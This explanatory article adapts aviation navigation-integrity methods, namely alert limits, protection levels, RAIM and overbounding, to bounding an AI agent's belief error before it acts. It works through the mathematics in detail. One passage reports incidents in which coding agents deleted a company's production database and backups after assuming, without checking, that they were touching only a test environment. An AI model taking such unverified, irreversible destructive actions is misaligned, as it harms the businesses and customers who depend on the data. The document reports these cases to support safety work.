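# Bounding how wrong an AI system's world model may be before it acts

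## What does navigation integrity mean, and what would be bounded in a learned agent?

Navigation integrity is the degree of trust that a user can place in a navigation system's output, including the system's ability to warn the user in time when that output is unfit for use. The concept comes from civil aviation. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS let a receiver work out its position from the travel times of radio signals, usually to within a few metres. But GPS was not designed for safety-of-life uses, and its satellites occasionally transmit badly wrong data. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* mentions a GPS broadcast of a faulty orbit that led to errors of more than 400 m. An aircraft descending through cloud towards a runway needs protection from such errors, so the equipment computes how wrong the position could be as well as the position itself.

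A pilot must decide whether to continue an approach or break it off without knowing the aircraft's true position. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, define the error at time *t* as the true position minus the estimate, *e*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ. An analyst with a surveyed reference point can calculate this error afterwards, but the pilot can't calculate it in flight because *x*ₜ is unknown.

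An artificial intelligence (AI) agent faces the same problem. An agent that carries out tasks on a company's computers acts on a picture of its surroundings, such as which files matter and which server is live, and it cannot compare that picture directly with the facts. It can collect more evidence, as a receiver can track more satellites, but at some point it must decide whether to delete a file. The idea is therefore to borrow the aviation scheme by computing a bound on the error in the agent's picture, stating a small probability that the bound is wrong, and permitting the action only while the bound stays within a limit fixed beforehand.

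### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

Aviation authorities judge a navigation system on four properties. Accuracy describes how close the indicated position usually is to the true one, and is conventionally quoted as the error that the system stays within 95% of the time. Integrity concerns the errors beyond that. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, integrity requirements refer to percentiles between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. They also involve an alarm, which accuracy requirements do not. Accuracy describes a system over its whole record, whereas integrity is used to decide, moment by moment, whether to use the system.

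Continuity is the probability that a service working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. Availability is the share of time in which the service meets all its requirements and an aircraft may use it. Both are needed because a monitor could satisfy integrity alone by sounding the alarm constantly. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) makes this point and adds that constant alerts could make a system unsafe as well as impractical. An alarm before the approach starts reduces only availability, and the crew waits or goes elsewhere. An alarm during the approach breaches continuity and the crew must abandon the approach, as explained in WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, a Stanford University web page from the late 1990s.

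### The four integrity quantities

Aviation uses four quantities to turn "trust" into something an engineer can check. The satellite-guided approach LPV-200 has specific figures for them. It gives an aircraft lateral and vertical guidance down to a decision height of 200 feet, about 60 m above the ground.

The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. For LPV-200 it is 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally. The time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between an error passing that limit and an effective warning, is 6 seconds. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no timely warning comes, and for LPV-200 it must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on the monitoring of satellite signals by the receiver itself, combines these into one requirement, which in words and numbers reads:

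P(vertical error > 35 m or horizontal error > 40 m, with no alert within 6 s) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach

A separate requirement covers accuracy: 95% of vertical errors must stay below 4 m. (The risk figure varies slightly between documents. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American working group, budgets for 1 in 10 million.)

The crew cannot check any of this in flight, because the inequality contains the true error, which they do not know. The fourth quantity, the protection level, is a bound on the current error that can be used instead. The receiver computes it in real time from the geometry of the satellites and from assumptions about how their signals go wrong, and the true error may exceed it only with the stated small probability. The crew may fly the approach only if the protection level is below the alert limit, whatever the true error is. The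 receiver does not need the planned operation as an input, since the crew can compare the same protection level with a 35 m limit or a 50 m one.

Protection levels are much larger than ordinary errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) gives measurements from October to December 2025 for WAAS, the network of ground stations and satellites that corrects GPS over North America and broadcasts the data for the bounds. At Kansas City, 95% of vertical errors were under 1.04 m, while the vertical protection level stayed below 20.35 m 99% of the time. The bound at its wider end was therefore about twenty times the 95% error. This caution reduces availability. When a magnetic storm disturbs the upper atmosphere, WAAS widens its bounds, and LPV-200 may become unavailable even though most positions are still good. Over the quarter,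 LPV-200 was available 100% of the time in Atlanta and 98.93% in Barrow, Alaska.

### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check such a system after the fact with a plot that the Stanford laboratory devised for WAAS. Each point represents one moment at a receiver whose true position is known from a survey. The horizontal axis shows the true error, and the vertical axis shows the computed protection level. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, so the bound held at every point above it. A horizontal line and a vertical line mark the alert limit.

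The LPV-200 vertical limit is 35 m. At Kotzebue, Alaska, the largest vertical error in the quarter covered by the FAA's data was 8.3 m, when the protection level was about 31 m. The protection level was greater than the error and less than the limit, so this point lies in the triangle above the diagonal and below the horizontal line, where the system is usable and safe.

On 3 December 2025, a disturbed ionosphere pushed the vertical error at Iqaluit in northern Canada to 11.1 m, the largest at any site that quarter. The protection level was about 45 m, which exceeded the vertical limit for LPV-200, so that approach counted as unavailable. The error was well inside the limit, but nobody on an aircraft could have known that. The same point counts as usable for a less demanding approach with a 50 m vertical limit.

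Invented numbers illustrate the remaining two cases. In the first, the error is 25 m and the protection level is 20 m. The system indicates that it is usable even though the error exceeds its bound, but the error is still within the 35 m limit for the operation. Engineers call this misleading information. In the second, the error is 45 m and the protection level is still 20 m. This output is hazardously misleading because the crew has permission to continue while the aircraft is further from its indicated height than the approach allows.

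| Case | True error | Protection level | Region for a 35 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzebue | 8.3 m | about 31 m | Usable and safe |
| Iqaluit | 11.1 m | about 45 m | Unavailable |
| Invented | 25 m | 20 m | Misleading |
| Invented | 45 m | 20 m | Hazardously misleading |

Sources use the word "hazardously" differently. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) applies it to any error above the protection level. The FAA does too, but only if the error stays above that level for more than 6.2 seconds. Navipedia applies it only to errors above the alert limit, and this narrower sense is the one to keep in mind. The FAA has counted no such event since WAAS opened to the public in August 2000, which is more impressive because its definition is wider.

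A plot with no misleading points is weaker evidence than it looks. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, pointed out that the usual plot calculates each position using all the satellites in view, so well-behaved satellites can mask one with a faulty bound. A real receiver may have lost track of some of those satellites. They recomputed the error and the bound for every combination of four or more satellites. For one bad day in the Canary Islands, on a European test system never meant for safety-critical use, the ordinary plot contained no misleading points and the recomputed one contained a great many.

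### Why a 95% interval is not a protection level

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly express doubt about an estimate with an interval that should contain the truth 95% of the time. Such an interval fails as a protection level even when it does contain the truth that often.

If vertical errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero and 95% of them are within 4 m, one standard deviation is about 2.04 m, because 95% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. The Technical Subgroup uses 5.33 standard deviations for a bound that may fail once in 10 million, which gives 10.9 m. The interval therefore has to be almost three times as wide, even with no satellite fault. The permitted failure rates differ by much more than the widths do, since 1 in 20 is 250,000 times as frequent as 2 in 10 million.

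Faults widen the gap. A Gaussian curve of this kind describes nominal error, the ordinary noise that is always present. It does not cover faults, which are rare errors of unknown size, such as the error from a satellite clock that starts to drift. The Technical Subgroup notes that rare faults drive the vertical protection level in WAAS, which helps explain why the bound at Kansas City reached 20 m when ordinary errors there were around 1 m. A few hundred past cases are enough to test a 95% interval, but they will probably contain no faults.

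Walter and colleagues insist that the aviation requirement applies in principle to each aircraft approach, even at the worst time and place where the service is declared available, rather than to an average over all conditions. A 95% interval may meet its rate over a year yet fail on most afternoons during a magnetic storm, and its success on calm days does not protect a pilot who flies on one of those afternoons.

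Yan and colleagues call this the difference between credibility and integrity. A reported uncertainty is credible if the evidence and modelling behind it justify it. Integrity requires the risk of hazardous use without a warning to stay below the limit set for a particular operation. An interval can be credible and still show that the error may be too large for landing. Integrity can also be calculated correctly from an error model that isn't credible.

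Their three scenarios show that the two judgements can differ. In the first, errors grow, but the system enlarges its reported uncertainty on good evidence and a warning reaches the user before the deadline. Accuracy is poor, but the reported uncertainty may still be credible, and nobody is in danger. In the second, the current error is small, but the designers have overlooked a dependence between two sensors, so the reported uncertainty is systematically too narrow and is not credible, even though no accident has revealed the problem. The third is an actual hazardous event, which calls for an investigation but does not by itself prove that the risk was above the permitted level, since a risk of 2 in 10 million is not zero.

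The paper's contribution is conceptual, since its scenarios are hypothetical and it offers no new measurements. Its distinction between credibility and integrity is still useful for AI. Much of what machine-learning researchers call calibration, which means checking that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, concerns credibility. Good calibration results can support an integrity argument, but they cannot replace the alert limit, the list of faults or the deadline for a warning.

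### The agent, its world model and its errors

A learned agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal and whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current examples are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Engineers connect these models to tools so that the text they produce can run commands, edit files or place orders.

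The agent's world model is the part of it that represents the state of the world and predicts what actions will do. In some systems this is a separate component with outputs that an engineer can read. In a language-model agent it is usually implicit, spread across the numbers inside the network and the notes in its working text, so nobody can point to where it is stored. A "belief" here means only a state of the program that stands for some fact and steers its actions, and doesn't imply consciousness. Belief error is the difference between what the world model represents and what is true, on a stated measure. An aircraft's position error is measured in metres, but most beliefs have no obvious measure, so somebody has to choose one.

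An agent assigned to reduce a company's storage bill finds a database whose name ends in "copy". The query log shows no reads for thirty days, and the company's inventory lists the database as a leftover from an old migration. The agent's world model therefore represents the database as an unused copy, and the agent's next command will delete it. Deleting it would save a little money each month if the belief is true, but would erase customers' orders, perhaps permanently, if it is false. Being wrong about the database's size or the migration date would do no harm, but the agent must be right about whether anyone still depends on the data.

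A coding agent made a mistake of this type in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a cloud storage volume, which belonged to the live database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the company's founder as saying that a single command deleted the database and its volume-level backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident register entry with an AI-generated summary.

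The newsletter robotcentral reported in *AI agent goes rogue* that the agent, when asked for an explanation, produced text stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. That would be a textbook belief error, though an explanation generated after the deletion is poor evidence of what the system represented beforehand. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), in which the later model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

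With the deletion in mind, each aviation quantity has a candidate counterpart, but the pairings are not equally good.

| Aviation quantity | Candidate counterpart in an agent | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Belief error: the database is live, the world model represents it as unused | In doubt: there is no natural unit |
| Accuracy | How often, or how nearly, such beliefs are right | Yes, where someone can check past cases |
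| Alert limit | The largest belief error at which the action is still acceptable | In doubt: it changes with every action, and a yes-or-no belief has no scale to set it on |
| Protection level | A bound on the present belief error, computed before the command runs | In doubt: it needs an error model and a list of faults |
| Time-to-alert | The longest delay before a warning stops the agent | In doubt: a warning after an irreversible deletion is useless |
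| Integrity risk | The probability, per action, of acting on a belief that is wrong beyond the limit, with no timely warning | Yes as a definition; the permitted figure is in doubt |
| Continuity | The probability that the monitor does not interrupt a task once it has begun | Yes |
| Availability | The share of time in which the bound is tight enough for the agent to act | Yes |

The easy pairings between navigation and a learned agent describe a service from outside, and they would apply to almost any machine with an alarm. The doubtful pairings all depend on what the error consists of, how large it can be and how it arises. A receiver can compute a protection level because specialists have already characterised the noise on each satellite's signal and estimated how often satellites fail. No comparable work exists for an agent's beliefs about databases.

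The Stanford diagram also works differently for a yes-or-no belief, such as whether a database is an unused copy. The error is either zero or total, and a total error exceeds any sensible limit. The region for misleading but harmless output vanishes, because no error is large enough to break the bound and small enough to tolerate. Aviation engineers learn a lot from how far their points lie from the diagonal. In the FAA's quarterly data, no vertical error at any site reached a third of its protection level, which is evidence of a safety margin obtained without a crash. A log of database deletions records only whether each belief was right or wrong, so an engineer would have to find a graded quantity underlying the belief before measuring a margin.

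## How does an aircraft receiver bound an error it cannot see?

Outside the region that the WAAS ground stations cover, a receiver must check for errors using only its own measurements. It can do this because it usually receives signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate a position. The receiver calculates its position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time, and checks how closely the answers agree. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

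Aircraft have used RAIM for horizontal guidance since 1993, according to the WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015). The original method relies on GPS alone and protects against only one faulty satellite at a time. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) uses several constellations, or separately run satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. It also covers simultaneous faults and, in its later form, vertical guidance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) announced standards for ARAIM in April 2025, which apply from 27 November 2025, according to its *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025). In *Advanced RAIM*, slides for an ICAO workshop in September 2026, Gerhard Berz of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol expected the horizontal service in about 2026 and the vertical one in about 2030.

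### The measurements and the possible faults

Measuring one length with four independent instruments is a simpler problem with the same structure. Each reading is the true length plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m. The designer accepts a false-alarm probability of 4 in a million and an integrity risk of 1 in 10 million. Both are close to the values that the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup allots to vertical guidance on an LPV-200 approach.

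The instruments have one unknown to find. A receiver has at least four, namely its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* describes both situations with one linear model:

*y* = *Gx* + *n*

Here *y* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknowns and *n* is the noise. The matrix *G* gives the change in each reading when an unknown changes by one unit. For the instruments it is a column of four ones, since an extra metre of length adds a metre to every reading. For a receiver it depends on the directions to the satellites. Distance isn't a linear function of position, so the receiver starts from a rough position, treats the relation as linear nearby, and repeats the calculation until the answer settles.

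A fault adds another term:

*y* = *Gx* + *F*ₖ*f*ₖ + *n*

The subscript *k* numbers the fault hypotheses. *F*ₖ marks the readings that fault *k* affects, and *f*ₖ is the size of the fault. If only the first instrument is faulty, *F*ₖ is the column (1, 0, 0, 0) and *f*ₖ is that instrument's extra error in metres. The algorithm makes no assumption about *f*ₖ, which could be one metre or a thousand. According to the textbook, a probability distribution wide enough to describe such faults would produce bounds too wide to use. The designer supplies only the fault prior *p*ₖ, the probability that fault *k* is present.

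If each instrument has a fault prior of 1 in 100,000 and instruments fail independently, any particular pair is faulty with probability 1 in 10 billion. There are six pairs, so the total for double faults is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 0.6% of the permitted integrity risk. Instead of monitoring for double faults, the designer can therefore assume that every one causes a dangerous error and subtract their whole probability from the risk budget. The Subgroup's algorithm does the same with rare combinations of satellite faults. Triple and quadruple faults are too rare to make a visible difference in this example.

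Five hypotheses remain, one in which all four instruments are sound and four in which exactly one is faulty. The hypotheses must not overlap, and together with the unmonitored cases they must cover everything that could happen.

### Leaving out each suspect in turn

If all four instruments are sound, the best estimate of the length is the mean of their readings, which has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 m. If one instrument is faulty, the mean of the other three is safer. Its standard deviation is larger, at 1/√3 = 0.577 m, but the suspected fault cannot affect it. A receiver does the equivalent with weighted least squares, which gives more weight to more precise measurements.

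Suppose the readings are 20.3, 19.6, 20.9 and 19.2 m. The overall mean is 20.0 m. Leaving out each instrument in turn gives means of 19.90, 20.13, 19.70 and 20.27 m, so the largest gap from the overall mean is 0.30 m. This comparison of the full solution with the partial ones is called solution separation.

Noise alone produces some gap, so the designer needs to know how large a gap is normal. Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues (2016), in *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 1*, give its variance as the variance of the partial solution minus that of the full one. For the instruments this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.289 m. The threshold for each gap follows from the false-alarm budget:

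*T*ₖ = *s*ₖ × *Q*⁻¹(*A* / 2*K*)

*T*ₖ is the threshold, *s*ₖ is the standard deviation of the gap, *A* is the false-alarm budget, and *K* is the number of faults to test for. *Q*(*u*) is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies more than *u* standard deviations above its mean, and *Q*⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The 2 is there because a gap can be positive or negative.

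Splitting a budget of 4 in a million equally across both sides of four tests gives each side 5 × 10⁻⁷. That corresponds to 4.89 standard deviations, so the threshold is 4.89 × 0.289 = 1.41 m. All four gaps are far below it, so the readings pass.

If the fourth instrument had read 27.2 m instead of 19.2 m, the overall mean would have been 22.0 m and the mean without that instrument 20.27 m. The gap of 1.73 m would have exceeded the threshold and raised an alarm. Leaving out any other instrument would have shifted the mean by 0.8 m or less, suggesting that the fourth was faulty.

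Identifying a faulty measurement takes more measurements than detecting that there is one. The textbook's example is two instruments that read 0 and 10 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. The difference between the readings is about seven times its standard deviation, so one instrument is almost certainly faulty, but the readings don't show which. With a single constellation, a receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, five to detect one faulty satellite and six to exclude it (Joerger and Pervan, 2016, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*).

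### The residual-based test

An older way to check the readings uses residuals, the differences between each reading and the value that the overall estimate predicts for it. The receiver squares the residuals, scales them by the expected noise and adds them up. In the fault-free example the residuals are 0.3, −0.4, 0.9 and −0.8, so the sum is 1.70. If noise is the only source of error, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, and a false-alarm probability of 4 in a million puts the threshold at about 27.8. With the fourth reading at 27.2 m the sum is 36.9, so this test would also have raised an alarm.

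Joerger and colleagues compared the two tests for three instruments measuring one quantity. In this case, the disagreements among the readings can be plotted as a point on a plane. The residual test raises an alarm when the point falls outside a circle, and solution separation raises one when it falls outside a hexagon. In their examples, the best possible boundary lay between the circle and the hexagon, and it was close to the hexagon under realistic navigation requirements.

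The Subgroup's algorithm includes the residual test as an optional sanity check alongside solution separation. If the residuals are too large but every gap between solutions is acceptable, the fault is probably one that the designers never listed. The algorithm then treats the protection level as invalid and does not try to exclude anything.

### The protection level equation

Readings that pass the tests can still contain a fault, so the protection level has to allow for a fault of unknown size.

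Suppose the fourth instrument is faulty and no alarm has sounded. The overall mean is then within 1.41 m of the mean of the other three. If the overall mean is wrong by more than some distance *PL*, the mean of the other three must be wrong by more than *PL* − 1.41 m. The fault does not affect those three instruments, so the chance of such an error depends only on ordinary noise and is the same whatever the size of the unknown fault *f*ₖ.

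Multiplying that chance by the fault prior gives the risk from one hypothesis. Adding up the hypotheses and setting the total equal to the available risk gives the protection level equation:

2*Q*(*PL* / *σ*₀) + Σₖ *p*ₖ *Q*((*PL* − *T*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ) = *R* − *U*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the four instruments |
|---|---|---|
| *PL* | Protection level, the unknown to solve for | 3.04 m |
| *Q* | Probability in the upper tail of a Gaussian | – |
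| *σ*₀ | Standard deviation of the full solution | 0.5 m |
| *σ*ₖ | Standard deviation of the solution that leaves out suspect *k* | 0.577 m |
| *p*ₖ | Fault prior of hypothesis *k* | 10⁻⁵ |
| *T*ₖ | Threshold on the gap between the two solutions | 1.41 m |
| Σₖ | Sum over the monitored faults | Four terms |
| *R* | Permitted integrity risk | 10⁻⁷ |
| *U* | Total prior of the unmonitored faults | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

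The first term is the risk when there is no fault, and its factor of 2 covers errors in both directions. The fault terms don't have this factor because a given fault pushes the estimate to one side. The first term already includes the small chance of an excessive error on the other side.

The equation cannot be solved for *PL* directly, so a computer tries values until the two sides match. At *PL* = 3.04 m, the fault-free term is 2*Q*(6.07), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. In each fault term, (3.04 − 1.41)/0.577 is about 2.81 standard deviations, which noise exceeds with probability 0.00245. Multiplying that probability by 10⁻⁵ and by the number of instruments, four, gives 9.81 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 9.94 × 10⁻⁸, which equals the right-hand side, 10⁻⁷ minus 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

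The protection level is therefore about 3.0 m, so the true length should lie between 17.0 and 23.0 m. If faults were impossible, 5.33 standard deviations of the mean, or 2.7 m, would have been enough. Allowing for the four possible faults adds the other 0.3 m or so.

The individual readings determine whether the tests pass, but they do not appear in the equation. Once the tests pass, the bound depends only on the instruments, the priors and the budgets, so aviation engineers can predict where and when a service will be available. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) compared six programs that separate groups had written for such predictions. In one comparison, 14 of the 15 pairs of programs met the groups' standard for good agreement, and no two protection levels differed by more than 0.6 m. This is good evidence that engineers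 can implement the algorithm consistently, but it does not test the priors, because every program used the same ones.

Two refinements make the bound larger. The first accounts for the risk that a monitor allowed to discard an instrument and carry on will discard the wrong one. The designer must therefore divide the risk budget among the possible choices before seeing the readings. With five equal shares, one for keeping all four instruments and one for each instrument the monitor might discard, the protection level rises from 3.0 to 3.3 m even when no instrument needs discarding.

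The second refinement extends the equation from a single moment to a whole approach, which is the period an aviation requirement covers. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) divides a 150-second approach by the 6-second time-to-alert and counts the risk from monitored faults up to 25 times. Reading the four instruments 25 times, with the same thresholds and no exclusion, would give a protection level of about 3.6 m.

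### Missed faults and false alarms

A fault in one instrument moves the overall mean by a quarter of the fault's size. Small faults usually escape detection but hardly affect the estimate, and large ones are easy to detect, so the dangerous faults are in between. The table shows three sizes of fault in the fourth instrument, with chances based on that instrument's own test alone.

| Size of fault | Average shift of the mean | Chance of no alarm | Chance that the error exceeds 3.04 m | Chance of both |
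|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.00 m | 92% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 7 m | 1.75 m | 12% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 10 m | 2.50 m | 0.008% | 14% | 0.001% |

The worst fault size is about 7 m. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is valid because the error of a least-squares estimate and the test result are independent when the noise is Gaussian. The protection level equation allows for a chance of 0.245%, four times the worst figure in the table, so it is cautious for this fault. A receiver could get a tighter bound by searching for the worst size directly. The textbook uses the simpler equation because real noise is not exactly Gaussian, which makes independence hard to guarantee.

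Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 7 m faults but also raise more alarms when every instrument is sound, and raising it would do the opposite. Reducing both missed faults and false alarms requires more instruments or better ones.

In this example, cutting false alarms a thousandfold, to 4 in a billion, raises the protection level surprisingly little, from 3.0 to 3.4 m, as the threshold rises from 1.41 to 1.76 m. Tolerating false alarms in 4 cases out of 100 lowers the threshold to 0.74 m but the protection level only to 2.7 m, because ordinary noise alone requires a protection level almost that high. Both results depend on how quickly a Gaussian tail shrinks, and would be different for noise with heavier tails.

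A moderately large error can also persist without an alarm even when the protection level is below the alert limit. The Subgroup was concerned that an LPV-200 approach could meet the 35 m limit and still tolerate such errors. It therefore added a requirement that the largest vertical threshold for faults with a prior probability of at least 1 in 100,000 must stay below 15 m.

### What happens when faults are common

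Now suppose the instruments are less reliable, each with a fault prior of 1 in 100. Double faults have a total probability of about 6 in 10,000, and triple faults about 4 in a million. Both totals are far above the risk budget of 1 in 10 million, so the designer must now monitor both kinds of fault.

There are now 14 fault combinations to test: four single, six double and four triple. Spreading the same false-alarm budget over 14 tests raises each threshold to 5.13 standard deviations of the gap. The gaps also become noisier as fewer instruments remain. A fault in all four instruments at once leaves nothing to compare, so its probability of 10⁻⁸ goes into *U*.

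| Faulty instruments | Combinations | Prior of each | *σ*ₖ | *T*ₖ | Total risk at the protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.58 m | 1.48 m | Negligible |
| 2 | 6 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 m | 2.57 m | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 4 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 m | 4.45 m | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | None | None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The risk column adds up to the permitted 10⁻⁷ when the protection level is about 6.4 m, more than twice the earlier figure. An operation with a 5 m alert limit could have gone ahead with the reliable instruments but not with these, even if the readings were identical.

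Triple faults are thousands of times rarer than single faults, but they account for almost all of the risk because they leave only one sound instrument, with its full 1 m of noise and nothing to check it against. The three faulty instruments may agree with each other and disagree with the sound one. The protection level must therefore also cover the case where the one is right, even though a majority vote would pick the three.

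The WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup observed in 2015 that a protection level can be roughly no better than the error bound of the weakest partial solution, so losing a single satellite may greatly enlarge it. The amount of computing also grows as satellite faults become more likely. For 20 satellites and a risk budget of 1 in 10 million, the subgroup counted 20 partial solutions when each satellite's prior probability of a fault is 1 in 100,000, 180 when it is 1 in 10,000, and possibly more than a thousand when it is 1 in 1,000.

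### Faults that no comparison can reveal

All these calculations assume that the instruments fail independently. Suppose instead that they share a reference scale, and a mistake in it adds 7 m to every reading. The original readings become 27.3, 26.6, 27.9 and 26.2 m. The mean rises from 20.0 to 27.0 m, and every partial mean also rises by 7 m. The gaps and residuals are unchanged, so no alarm sounds. With the original fault priors, the calculation still gives a protection level of 3.0 m, although the error is now about 7 m.

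The linear model makes the reason plain. If a fault shifts the readings by exactly *Gd*, where *d* is some change in the unknowns, then:

*y* = *Gx* + *Gd* + *n* = *G*(*x* + *d*) + *n*

These are the readings that fault-free instruments would give if the true value were *x* + *d*, so the fault becomes an error in the estimate. A more sensitive test would not detect it, since the data are the same in both cases, and neither would more instruments that use the same faulty scale.

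The only way to account for such a fault is through its prior. Suppose the shared scale has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Every partial solution includes this fault, so its whole prior goes into *U*, which becomes ten times the permitted risk. The right-hand side of the equation is then about −9 × 10⁻⁷, but the left-hand side is a sum of probabilities and cannot be negative, so no value of *PL* solves the equation. Widening the bound to a kilometre would not help, because the fault would be just as likely and the shift could be larger than a kilometre.

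The protection level rises little before the prior probability of a common-mode fault reaches the whole risk budget, at which point no finite bound exists. If the prior is half of the budget, the protection level for the reliable instruments rises from 3.0 to 3.2 m. At 99% of the budget, it is still only about 3.8 m. A designer who underestimates the prior by a small factor could therefore publish a reasonable-looking bound when none exists.

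A limit on the size of the common-mode fault would make the bound finite again. If the scale can never be wrong by more than 2 m, adding 2 m to the original protection level gives a sufficient bound of 5.0 m. If neither the fault's probability nor its size has a limit, the bound is infinite. The same restriction applies to satellites. According to the 2015 report, the airborne algorithm can protect against only a limited number of simultaneous worst-case faults.

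Satellite operators have seen faults with a shared cause. To work out orbits, a ground control centre needs the Earth's exact rotation rate and the current direction of its axis. If these values are wrong, the centre can send wrong orbits to many satellites, and the errors may be consistent with a different position on the ground. The 2015 report mentions such a fault on one GPS satellite on 17 June 2012, and a possible one across the whole Russian GLONASS constellation on 1 and 2 April 2014.

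Advanced RAIM deals with this by using a second constellation, such as Galileo, that has its own ground control. The receiver can then also test the hypothesis that all of GPS is wrong by computing a position from Galileo alone. A GPS-wide fault now creates a gap between that position and the one computed from both constellations, so the receiver can again compute a finite bound if Galileo has enough well-placed satellites in view.

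Protecting against constellation-wide faults reduces availability. The 2015 report simulated LPV-200 service with one satellite missing from each constellation and a 1 m standard deviation for satellite clock and orbit errors. When the prior probability of a constellation-wide fault was 1 in 10,000, 81% of the area between 70° north and 70° south had the service at least 99.5% of the time. When the prior was 1 in 100 million, low enough for the receiver to ignore the fault, the whole area did.

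Even with two satellite constellations, a receiver cannot check for a common-mode fault, an error that moves both together. According to the textbook, aviation neglects this fault because specialists have judged it sufficiently unlikely. The receiver cannot test that judgement from its own measurements.

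## What must be known about the errors before such a bound holds?

A receiver cannot tell from one set of readings how noisy its satellites usually are or how often they fail, so it must be given those figures beforehand. In Advanced RAIM, the aircraft will receive them in an integrity support message, a short list of numbers that aviation authorities base on the satellite operators' commitments and on years of monitoring. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) identifies four numbers as critical to safety. Two are the probabilities of a fault on a single satellite and of a fault across a constellation. The other two describe the ordinary errors in the measured distance to a satellite: an overbound on their random part and a limit on their bias, or constant offset. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the plan to broadcast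 the message from GPS was still going through the system's change process in April 2026.

### The five assumptions

The bound depends on five assumptions, each of which supports particular terms of the protection level equation.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Terms it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | Large ordinary errors are no more common than the Gaussian model allows | *Q*, *σ*₀, *σ*ₖ and the thresholds *T*ₖ |
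| Independence, or known dependence | The noise on one measurement is unrelated to the noise on another, and separate faults do not tend to coincide | *σ*₀ and *σ*ₖ, which come from adding variances, and the priors of multiple faults, which come from multiplying single ones |
| Complete fault list | Every possible fault is either in the sum or among the unmonitored cases | Σₖ and *U* |
| Fault priors | Each fault is no more likely than its stated probability | *p*ₖ and *U* |
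| Stability over time | Figures from past data still apply today | All of the above |

A small mistake in the assumptions about ordinary noise can raise the risk more than a similar mistake about faults. In the example with four instruments, the protection level was 3.0 m for a risk of 1 in 10 million. If the designer assumed that the noise had a standard deviation of 1 m but it is 1.2 m, the true risk is about 8 in 10 million. A correlation of 0.1 between the instruments' noise roughly triples the risk. Underestimating all four fault priors by 20% raises the risk by only about 20%.

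### Overbounding

Trilles, Maliet and colleagues point out in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* that real ranging errors do not exactly follow a Gaussian distribution, especially in the tails. Engineers therefore replace the real distribution with an overbound, a simpler distribution whose tails are at least as heavy.

Checking each instrument's errors only at the extreme is not enough to justify a bound on the mean of several readings. A Gaussian model allows errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations once in 10 million cases, and an engineer could confirm that each instrument's real errors go beyond that point no more often. But suppose each of four instruments always has an error of exactly +5 m or −5 m, independently and with equal chances, and the designer assumes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. No error ever exceeds 5.33 m, so every instrument passes.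 The Gaussian model puts the bound for the mean of the four readings at 2.7 m, but all four errors have the same sign one time in eight, and then the mean is wrong by 5 m. The bound therefore fails in one case out of eight instead of one in 10 million.

Because a receiver combines its ranges into one position, an overbound is useful only if it survives the adding of errors. Bruce DeCleene of the FAA proposed a condition in 2000 that does. Let *F*(*x*) be the cumulative distribution, the probability that an error is at most *x*. A distribution *O* overbounds the real error *E* if:

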